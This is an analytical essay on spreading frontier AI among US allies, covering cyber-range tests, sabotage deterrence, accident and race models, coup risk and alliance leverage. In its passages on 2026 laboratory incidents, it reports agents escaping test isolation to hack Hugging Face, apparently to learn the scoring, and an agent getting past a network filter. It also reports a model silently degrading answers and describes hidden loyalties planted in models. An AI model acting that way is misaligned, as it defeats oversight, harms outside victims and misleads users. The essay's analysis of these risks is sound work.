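AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that the test could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

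By May a newer version of the same model was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares these results with a longer trend in the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

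AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Two OpenAI models took control of the range's research section in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
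| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur gives the run counts for December in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that a fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

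Several things made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching it. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without having to break in first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not prove AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

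A separate test points to the same gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models seem to be improving much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. If that continues, an ally will still have a good chance of stopping an attack if alert security staff monitor its networks, but very little chance if no one does.

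The allied agencies had already drawn a similar lesson in June 2026, when the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the intelligence partnership known as the Five Eyes, jointly warned business leaders about AI. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says that frontier models will probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and it adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." It advises companies to install security fixes faster, replace old systems, limit who can reach important ones, use AI in defence, and assume that breaches will occur. Because the statement is addressed to companies, it doesn't show how governments might retaliate. Still, the agencies advised preparing for attacks that get through, even though two of the five countries have nuclear weapons and the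 group consists of the leading AI power and its close allies.

### A repair that protects every ally

Allies run largely the same operating systems, web browsers and network equipment. If one government finds a flaw in such a product and tells the maker, the maker's fix protects every ally that installs it. This gives optimists about the spread of AI an argument that Waltz could not make for the spread of nuclear weapons, where nothing comparable happens.

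Suppose each government with a frontier model has a 20% chance of finding and reporting a given flaw, and that the governments search independently. The chance that at least one of n governments reports it is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one government, 67% for five and 89% for ten. With these invented numbers, the fifth or even the tenth ally to get the model makes all the others noticeably safer.

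Governments that use the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so their searches will not be independent. If, for example, the model can detect only a quarter of all flaws, and each government has an 80% chance of finding any flaw the model can detect, then one government has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw. Five governments have a combined chance of about 25%, and so do ten, because more searches will not find the flaws that the model can't detect.

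Governments may also keep the flaws they find secret, because an intelligence service can use an unrepaired flaw to spy on an adversary. British hospitals were exposed to the Windows flaw the NSA had found for as long as the agency kept it secret. If each government has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw and reports only half of what it finds, it has a 10% chance of reporting that flaw and a 10% chance of keeping it secret. As more governments acquire the AI, more would report flaws, but more would also keep them secret.

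| Holders | Reported, if all search independently and report | Reported, if all share the model's blind spots | Reported, if each withholds half | Known to a holder but reported by none, if each withholds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 25% | 65% | 24% |

A flaw that governments know about and keep secret is more dangerous than one that nobody has found, because a thief or a careless official can release it. This risk is more than twice as high with ten holders as with one. It eventually falls, because with enough holders somebody will report nearly every flaw. If allies used models from different suppliers, fewer flaws would escape all of them, and the allies would get closer to the first column of percentages. An agreement to report everything would also help, but each intelligence service would have a reason to cheat.

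Even an honest report of a software flaw doesn't help until somebody acts on it. Through Project Glasswing, which Epoch AI values at more than $100 million, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. In the project's early results, the model found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. Maintainers have probably repaired more since then, but while a backlog remains, another government's reports mainly add to it. An ally that can't find new flaws could still help a great deal by paying programmers to write repairs.

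Many attacks do not rely on software flaws of this sort. Some exploit weak passwords, which a software maker cannot fix at, for example, a Danish waterworks. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's account of several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools to find systems reachable from the internet and try lists of weak passwords.

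Each organisation has to examine its own systems for weaknesses like these, and a frontier model can help. During a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform. Among other things, staff found and fixed a mistake in its cloud settings that let an attacker impersonate other users. The repair protected AISI but not other allies such as Denmark, though they might learn from the example. There is still good reason to give many allies access, but much of the benefit comes from each ally securing its own systems. Hosted access is enough for that work and for reporting flaws in shared software, as long as the supplier keeps the service running.

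### How more effort changes the balance

If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, attackers gain as well as defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this sort of problem in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which models what happens in ground invasions and attacks through software flaws when both sides put in more effort. In both models, extra effort helps the attacker while the total effort is low and helps the defender once it is high enough.

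In a simple model, an attacker and a defender each have the same probability s of finding any given flaw, independently of each other, and the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found the flaw and the defender has not, which happens with probability s(1 − s). This probability is 9% when s is 10%, 25% when s is 50%, and about 1% when s is 99%. A program with ten such flaws would be open to attack 61%, 94% and 9% of the time respectively. The attacker does best when s is 50%, because it finds half the flaws and the defender misses half of those.

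On this view, allies should move quickly through the middle range of skill. But the calculation also assumes instant repair, and for that the Glasswing backlog matters more than the models' skill. If the defender repairs only half the flaws it finds, the attacker's probability becomes s(1 − s/2). It keeps rising with s, reaching about 50% for each flaw when s is 99%, so greater skill never starts to favour the defender. Spreading frontier AI without also spreading the means to repair software could leave allies worse off.

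Defenders have a head start while suppliers control access to the best models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. None of the open-weight models in the comparison had matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the next gap may be longer. But if it is six months, an ally that waits five months for access has one month to look for its own weaknesses before anyone can download an equivalent model. For defence, the timing of an ally's access may therefore matter more than its extent.

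### Sabotage before a breakthrough

A rival has little opportunity to stop an ally from obtaining hosted access, because a supplier can open an account in days. The long period of danger that Montgomery and Yoshihara describe for a Japanese nuclear programme has no real equivalent here, although a rival that has already secretly penetrated the ally's networks may be tempted to exploit them during the months before the ally finishes repairing them. A rival has more time to act against a state that trains its own frontier models, because that state has to spend several years building large data centres that its enemies can see.

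*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would try to stop a state from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might gain weapons that others could not resist, perhaps even a way to find every submarine or mobile launcher on which another state's nuclear deterrent depends. A state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals reason to sabotage the project first. They could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this shared exposure to sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already exists. They expect fear of sabotage to discourage states from racing ahead alone, and they want governments to make the arrangement safer by building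 data centres far from cities, opening them to some inspection and agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance.

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. The three other states whose nuclear programmes have suffered preventive strikes are Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally bound by treaty to defend it. Japan and Germany have such an ally, so the record suggests they would be safer than those countries, though it contains very few cases.

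In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70%). In that case, China would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of about 25% for the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

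The same figures are more worrying for allies, because sabotage would harm them whether or not it persuaded Washington to stop. On Delaney's figures, the chance of serious sabotage is 42%, and the chance that it happens and Washington refuses to back down is about 17%. These are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, so the exact values mean little. But even if the theory is wrong about how the confrontation ends, it could still be right that an attack will come.

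Delaney also notes that theft and sabotage are partly substitutes. If China expects to steal an American model soon after its completion, or to catch up in some other way, it has less to fear and less reason to attack. He suggests that people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race should not want data centres to reach the highest level of security. That advice conflicts with the premise of safe custody. Strong security makes theft less likely, but it could also leave a frightened rival to choose between accepting defeat and using force.

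Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, doubt that the threat would work at all. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sums up their objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and one of them might attack because of a mistake. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAIM relies on each side's readiness to attack first, whereas the Cold War nuclear balance relied on each side's ability to strike back.

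Delaney and Mazarr disagree about how many targets a saboteur would have to destroy. Delaney thinks AI computing is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage, but he is only asking for a delay of six months, which destroying a few of the largest sites might achieve. Stopping a determined country for good would take much more, and the hundreds of targets Mazarr describes look like a serious obstacle to that. Delaney also replies that a vague threshold can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably take more liberties if they knew it would never happen.

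Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give a rival enough reason to attack. The December test is some evidence against this, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it every time. But a test that records only success or failure exaggerates such jumps, since a model may improve steadily for months before it first succeeds. A rival's intelligence service might also see only the headline result and overestimate the jump.

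### One programme or several

As an alternative to mutual sabotage, Mazarr proposes that states promise not to attack one another's AI and make their own AI hard to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing it. Allied programmes would be one way to disperse it. If a saboteur has a 70% chance of disabling any one site, a single site survives 30% of the time, while at least one of five sites survives 83% of the time if the attacks are independent. They might not be independent, because allied sites may use the same chips and management software, and one corrupted update could then reach all five. Dispersal also helps less if four of the five programmes are small, because a rival can set the whole alliance back by disabling the large one.

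Several programmes also give a rival more occasions for alarm than one would. If each had a 5% chance in any year of looking like a dash for superintelligence, whether or not it was one, five programmes would have a 23% chance of causing at least one scare in a given year. The rival's fear would depend partly on whether the allies shared their work. China might see five laboratories that pooled their results as a single enormous American project. It might find competing laboratories easier to accept, because any one government would be less likely to gain sole control of superintelligence.

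The risk of attack also depends on where the sites are. Delaney thinks China would hesitate to strike American soil for fear of retaliation. A data centre in an allied country might look like a less risky target, particularly for cyber sabotage that the attacker could deny. Washington would then have to decide whether a damaged data centre abroad was worth a confrontation. Every ally would fear abandonment if it did nothing, but retaliating would mean that the ally's programme had drawn the United States into a conflict it had not chosen.

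Much of this danger comes from producing new models. An ally's copy of a finished model can keep working if an attacker disables the supplier's computers, without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. A rival would gain little by bombing the ally's data centre in peacetime, unless the ally had begun to train a successor there. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, so the ally would need a way to show the rival which it was doing.

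## How the number of holders affects accidents and racing

An ally can have an accident with its own AI system even if no enemy attacks it. Each additional holder is another that could fail to keep its system safe, which seems to be a reason not to spread the technology at all. The strength of this reason depends on what causes the accidents and on whether the new holders only use models or also compete to build them.

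### Adding up the accidents

If each of n holders has a probability p of a serious accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one accident that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, an invented figure, the probability would be 2% for one holder, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. Over a decade, ten holders would have an 87% chance of at least one accident.

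The formula assumes that all holders are equally careful. Sagan's work on military organisations suggests they won't be, and an ally that has just received a model has had less practice with it than its supplier. The formula also uses the number of governments that hold a model, but how much they use it may matter more. If Japanese agencies use a model to check networks that American agencies would otherwise have checked with it, the number of holders rises but total use stays the same. A single government that ran ten thousand copies of a model with little supervision might have more accidents than ten governments that each ran a few.

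Independence is the least realistic assumption, because allies that run the same model share its faults. For example, a model might sometimes delete the backups when it repairs a certain kind of database. Suppose this fault accounts for the whole 2% risk, and in any given year it causes an accident either in every country that has the model or in none. The chance of at least one accident then stays at 2% even with ten holders, but any accident affects all ten.

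The ten countries would average 0.2 accidents a year in total, whether the accidents were independent or came from a shared fault. Independent accidents would mostly happen one at a time, so countries whose hospitals and power grids still worked could send engineers to the one in trouble. A shared fault would hit all ten countries at once, leaving none with engineers to spare. If damage grows with the square of the number of countries hit in the same year, the expected damage is about eight times as high with a shared fault.

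A shared fault is easier to repair, at least when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier can correct it once for everybody or switch the model off. Allies that hold their own copies of the weights must each install the correction, which may not work on a copy that an ally has retrained. The first ally to have an accident could warn any others not yet affected, but its government would have to admit what had happened.

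### What happened at the laboratories in 2026

No record of accidents with frontier AI in government hands is long enough to estimate p. The nearest evidence comes from the companies that build the models, which also test AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions without step-by-step instructions. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills in which they were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

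OpenAI says it identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

These companies know the models better than any customer does, and they lose money and trust when they fail publicly. They still failed to keep their agents inside a test, and they were slow to notice or disclose it. An ally with less practice should not expect to do better just by being careful. If any breach of an outside system counts as an accident, 2% a year looks much too low for an organisation that does such testing. At 50% a year, five holders would almost certainly have at least one accident, so it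 would be more useful to count the accidents and assess how bad each was.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about governments. Developers test the attacking skills of new models on a large scale, before anyone knows how those models behave. A finance ministry that uses a finished model to look for flaws in its tax software does nothing as risky. A military cyber command might run tests very similar to the developers', and it would run them in secret. Outsiders learned of the July attack because the victim was a company that chose to publish it. A government whose agents broke into a foreign network might classify the whole affair, which would prevent other allies from learning from the mistake.

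### When the most optimistic government decides

A government can cause harm through a deliberate decision made in good faith. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way this happens, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Several actors who all want a good result can each take a step that affects the whole group. Each has to estimate whether the step is wise, and estimates contain errors. The step happens as soon as one actor thinks it worthwhile, so in practice the most optimistic actor decides for the group.

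Suppose several allied governments hold a model's weights, and each considers letting the model hunt for hackers across the internet without human approval. Suppose also that this would be a mistake, and that each government independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one government, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. If five governments agreed to go ahead only when a majority approved, the chance would fall below 1%.

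Each additional ally makes it more likely that at least one will find a given software flaw, but also that at least one will misjudge a risky step, and one government's error can harm everybody. A tenth ally may therefore help find flaws but add to the danger if it decides independently whether to take risky steps.

Allied governments talk to each other, which helps, but they also read the same test results. If they all relied on one misleading evaluation, they would all make the same mistake. The risk would then be 10% for any number of governments, and a majority vote would give no protection. The curse also applies only where a government can act alone. A supplier of hosted access can protect against the most optimistic customer by refusing to let any customer remove a safeguard. However, an overcautious supplier could also block something useful.

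### A model of racing

An ally that trains its own frontier models joins a competition, which may change how careful the other competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. As the EA Forum's *AI race* notes, the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions.

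Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and doesn't care who wins when e is 0.

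If each team knows its own capability but not the others', its best level of precaution is s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), capped at 1. More capable teams take more care because they can do so and still compete. More rivals and greater enmity make a team of given capability less careful. The next table gives the resulting chance of disaster. A maximum capability of 1 means that a team can gain as much from dropping its precautions as from being highly skilled. With a maximum of 4, skill matters much more.

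| Teams | μ = 1, enmity 0.2 | μ = 1, enmity 1 | μ = 4, enmity 0.2 | μ = 4, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 54% | 83% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 68% | 91% | 0.3% | 64% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding a few can reduce it when skill matters a lot and enmity is low. Under those conditions, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 0.3%. Each team is a little less careful, but the best of the five is likely to be very capable, and a very capable team can win while taking full precautions. With twenty teams, however, the risk rises to 21%.

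The result also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), again up to 1, and more teams never reduce the danger. If every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team would drop its own precautions to get ahead. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, so a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2 give a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Adding teams shrinks the lead on average, which again increases the danger.

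*Racing to the precipice* finds that risk rises as teams learn more about each other, a result it calls surprising. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revisited the question for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that openness is dangerous in a decisive race, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this does not hold for less decisive races. States that learn they are close compete harder, and states that learn they are far apart relax. The second effect is stronger when small leads matter less.

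The main advantage of proliferation among allies should be their low enmity. In the table, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 run much less risk than five with an enmity of 1. But the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, and a real race would include China. A Japanese laboratory might be nearly as pleased by an American success as by its own, but China would see that laboratory as another hostile team and another reason to hurry. Companies also do most of the racing, and they compete fiercely even when their governments are friendly or when, like OpenAI and Anthropic, they are from the same country.

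### Why other models give a different answer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which the worst possible number of competitors is two. Each player decides how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone. Only the boldest player's choice affects the danger, so a more cautious player gives up strength without making anybody safer. The cautious players therefore loosen their restrictions until all the players are equally reckless, and how reckless they become depends on the player that most wants to win.

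With N players, the advantage from being slightly bolder than the rest is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small edge over many competitors is less likely to change who wins. Polborn concludes that additional players reduce recklessness, at least when victory is worth much less than avoiding a catastrophe. On this account, a single developer would still be the safest, but an ally that cares less about winning than the United States or China would not raise the danger by joining, and might lower it.

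This model leaves out the risk that the accident formula describes. It treats the fatal threshold as a property of the technology, so ten equally bold players are no more likely to cross it than one. That may be right for whether superintelligence would escape human control, but it is wrong for accidents such as a badly configured network, where each holder can make its own mistake.

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with the more familiar result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the author of the 1982 nuclear model.) The paper models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part on speed. Beyond a critical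 number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms spend some of the extra on precautions. An ally might therefore do more good by paying for safety work at an existing developer than by founding a new one. A public project that puts safety before speed is an exception, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can make private competitors more cautious. Allied governments would have to persuade other developers that their laboratory was less concerned with speed, which might be difficult if they had founded it for fear of falling behind.

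Most allied laboratories would start from behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game were drawn to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later choices once the researchers controlled for earlier moves and position in the race. The experiment studied individuals, not governments, but it is a reason to doubt that choosing cautious allies would be enough, since a cautious government in last place may behave much like a reckless one.

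Trust among holders could reduce racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may race to ruin in every equilibrium. Allies have long practice reading each other's intentions, so they should be less prone to this than the United States and China are.

Researchers also disagree about whether speed is the problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and thinks a faster and more open race might be steadier. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) favour caution. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing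 to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Several new allied programmes might provoke China.

### Sharing knowledge to slow a race

A leader may be able to keep a competitor out of a race by giving it some of what it wants. In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a laggard who do research over many periods. Discoveries come at unpredictable times, and some turn out to harm both sides when first used. Whoever first develops "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other side suffers a loss. In each period, either side can share some of its results.

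The laggard can sometimes agree to give up one dangerous line of research if the leader shares other discoveries. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons contains a similar bargain. States that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civil nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it not to race. If the leader paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind each year, until it could no longer threaten to race and the leader had no reason to pay. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already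 tested, so it need not repeat the leader's mistakes.

*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the final prize is large, such a deal requires a gap between leader and laggard that is neither too small nor too large. If early AI advances are not very valuable, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind. If early advances are valuable too, the laggard must be close enough to worry the leader. The second case looks more realistic because frontier AI already earns its developers a lot of money. Most allies are probably too far behind to force such a bargain, so they would have to ask for American knowledge as a favour or offer something else for it.

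The model has only two players, so it cannot show what happens when knowledge that Washington shares with an ally leaks to China. It also leaves out spending on safety, although Stafford and Trager expect that a laggard's withdrawal would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. The exchange would be hard to measure because there is no agreed unit of research progress, but Stafford and Trager show that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring.

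A leader could share only safety methods, which would lower every holder's risk of accidents without necessarily making anyone's models stronger. Nuclear states have a mixed record of sharing such methods. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety even in the worst years of the Cold War, but that experienced nuclear states have not always passed their methods on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research between rivals could, among other dangers, advance the other side's capabilities and reveal sensitive information. These dangers are smaller between allies, who already trust one another with military secrets. If Washington gives an ally a model but withholds its methods for supervising it, it raises the accident risk (p in the accident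 formula) for no obvious gain.

### The danger of a single holder

Most of these arguments favour a small number of holders, but a single holder may not be the safest, mainly because of the risk of a coup. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint if it surpassed the top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

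A head of state might replace soldiers with machines that obey only one person. The chief executive of an AI company could act less visibly by replacing engineers with obedient AI systems and ordering them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty to its successors until an army bought one of them. A small group might also keep the strongest model for itself and use it to plan a seizure of power.

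Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, though still serious with several, and that a coup in the leading country could leave the same people controlling much of the world. Its proposals include sharing capabilities with several independent groups and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Allied governments with their own frontier AI could serve a similar purpose. A British institute with strong models might detect a hidden loyalty in an American model, and an ally with its own model weights could defend itself against whoever had taken over in Washington. Hosted access would be of little use because the new rulers could cut it off.

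Each new holder is another country where a coup could happen. Suppose a sole holder has a 1% chance of a coup each year, and competition from other holders cuts the risk to 0.5% for each. Five holders then have about a 2.5% chance a year of at least one coup. Coups would be more frequent, but four other holders would remain to resist each one. Giving an ally's president a copy of the weights does not make the president more accountable to courts or parliament. When Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted it down within hours, helped by many soldiers' reluctance to use force, which obedient machines might not have shown.

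Those who prefer a monopoly argue that if advanced AI makes it cheap to build weapons that nobody can defend against, every independent holder could cause a catastrophe, and concentrated power may be the lesser evil. Safeguards inside a single project could reduce the danger of a coup. For example, outside experts could search its models for hidden loyalties, and the models could refuse to help anyone evade the law. Forethought recommends such measures too, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power.

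Several governments might instead control one project together. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think an international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than other arrangements, but that governments might have to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than a non-proliferation regime or one based on verification.

The coup argument concerns AI much more capable than today's, while mistakes in custody are already happening. A copy of a model taken now would be badly out of date by the time of such a coup, so an ally that wanted a copy as insurance against one would have to obtain and guard every new generation of models.

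## Dependence, leverage and the 2026 disputes over allied access

An ally that guards its own copy of every new model protects itself against its supplier as well as its enemies. The premise of lasting alignment concerns both the ally's continued friendship and the influence that the leading power gives up. The nuclear debate focuses on recipients that changed sides, such as Pakistan and China. No recipient of frontier AI changed sides in 2026, but the US government changed the terms of access at least four times between June and October.

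### Abandonment, entrapment and moral hazard

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the two fears of allies, abandonment and entrapment, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state can abandon its ally by breaking a treaty, staying neutral in a dispute, withholding help that the ally expected, or befriending the ally's enemy. Entrapment happens when a state has to fight for an ally's interests that it shares only in part or not at all.

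Reducing one fear usually increases the other. If Japan worried that Washington might leave it to face China alone, it could make itself more valuable by promising firm support over Taiwan, but it would then be more likely to end up in a war there. Washington has a similar problem, because a firm promise reassures Japan but may also make it bolder. Snyder thought much depended on how badly each partner needs the alliance: how much help it would want in a war, how much of that its ally can supply, and whether it could get the help elsewhere. The partner that needs the alliance less can credibly threaten to leave.

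Economists call it moral hazard when insured people take more risks because somebody else bears part of the loss. Protected allies can do the same, as Britain and France did in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the canal, they planned an invasion with Israel and hid the plan from President Eisenhower, who had advised against force. They assumed that at worst he would stand aside. The Soviet Union then hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. Eisenhower wanted the invasion to stop, but he couldn't let Moscow attack two members of NATO, so his government had to warn off the Soviet Union while it was trying to restrain Britain and France.

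Washington also had leverage. The invasion set off a run on the pound, and the United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to leave. Britain already had atomic bombs, but they were no use against a currency crisis, and it accepted a ceasefire within about a week of its first air raids.

Britain and France drew opposite lessons from the Suez crisis. Britain moved closer to the United States, which agreed in 1958 to share nuclear weapons knowledge. France continued developing its own bomb, tested it in 1960, and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. French work on the bomb had begun before Suez, so the crisis probably hastened the programme rather than caused it.

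The kind of access an ally has to frontier AI affects moral hazard. Suppose an ally is considering a provocation, such as a cyberattack on a rival. It gains 5 units if its protector backs it and loses 20 if its protector does not. It should go ahead if it thinks the chance of backing is above 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. If the ally has its own copy of a frontier model and can defend its networks alone, it might lose only 10 units in an unsupported fight, and the threshold falls to 67%. If it relies on hosted access that an angry protector would cut off, it might lose 30, and the threshold rises to 86%. The numbers are invented, but a supplier that hands over model weights does give up this kind of restraint on its ally.

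### How each fear depends on the kind of access

| What the ally has | What Washington can withhold | When the ally feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The model itself | Within hours |
| Possession | The next model | After some months |
| Production | More chips | When it trains its next model |

A supplier that hosts an AI model can abandon an ally at any time, without a war or a broken treaty, and the ally may not even notice. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, describes a case of undisclosed limits in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised after it emerged that its new model, Fable 5, had been silently limiting its answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy its technology. Allied governments were not the target, but a ministry subjected to the same method might spend weeks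 checking its networks with a worse model than it thought it had.

Hosted access also exposes the ally to entrapment. A government that has built its cyber defences around an American model would find it hard to stay out of an American war if doing so might mean losing the model. Washington runs less risk of being drawn into the ally's conflicts, because the supplier can close the account if someone notices the misuse in time.

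These positions largely reverse when the ally has its own copy of a model. The ally can then refuse to join a war without losing the model. Washington cannot switch off a copy in Seoul if South Korea uses it to attack North Korea, and North Korea may blame the United States for the attack. If the ally produces its own models, Washington has even less influence and also comes to fear abandonment, because the ally could supply those models to states that Washington distrusts.

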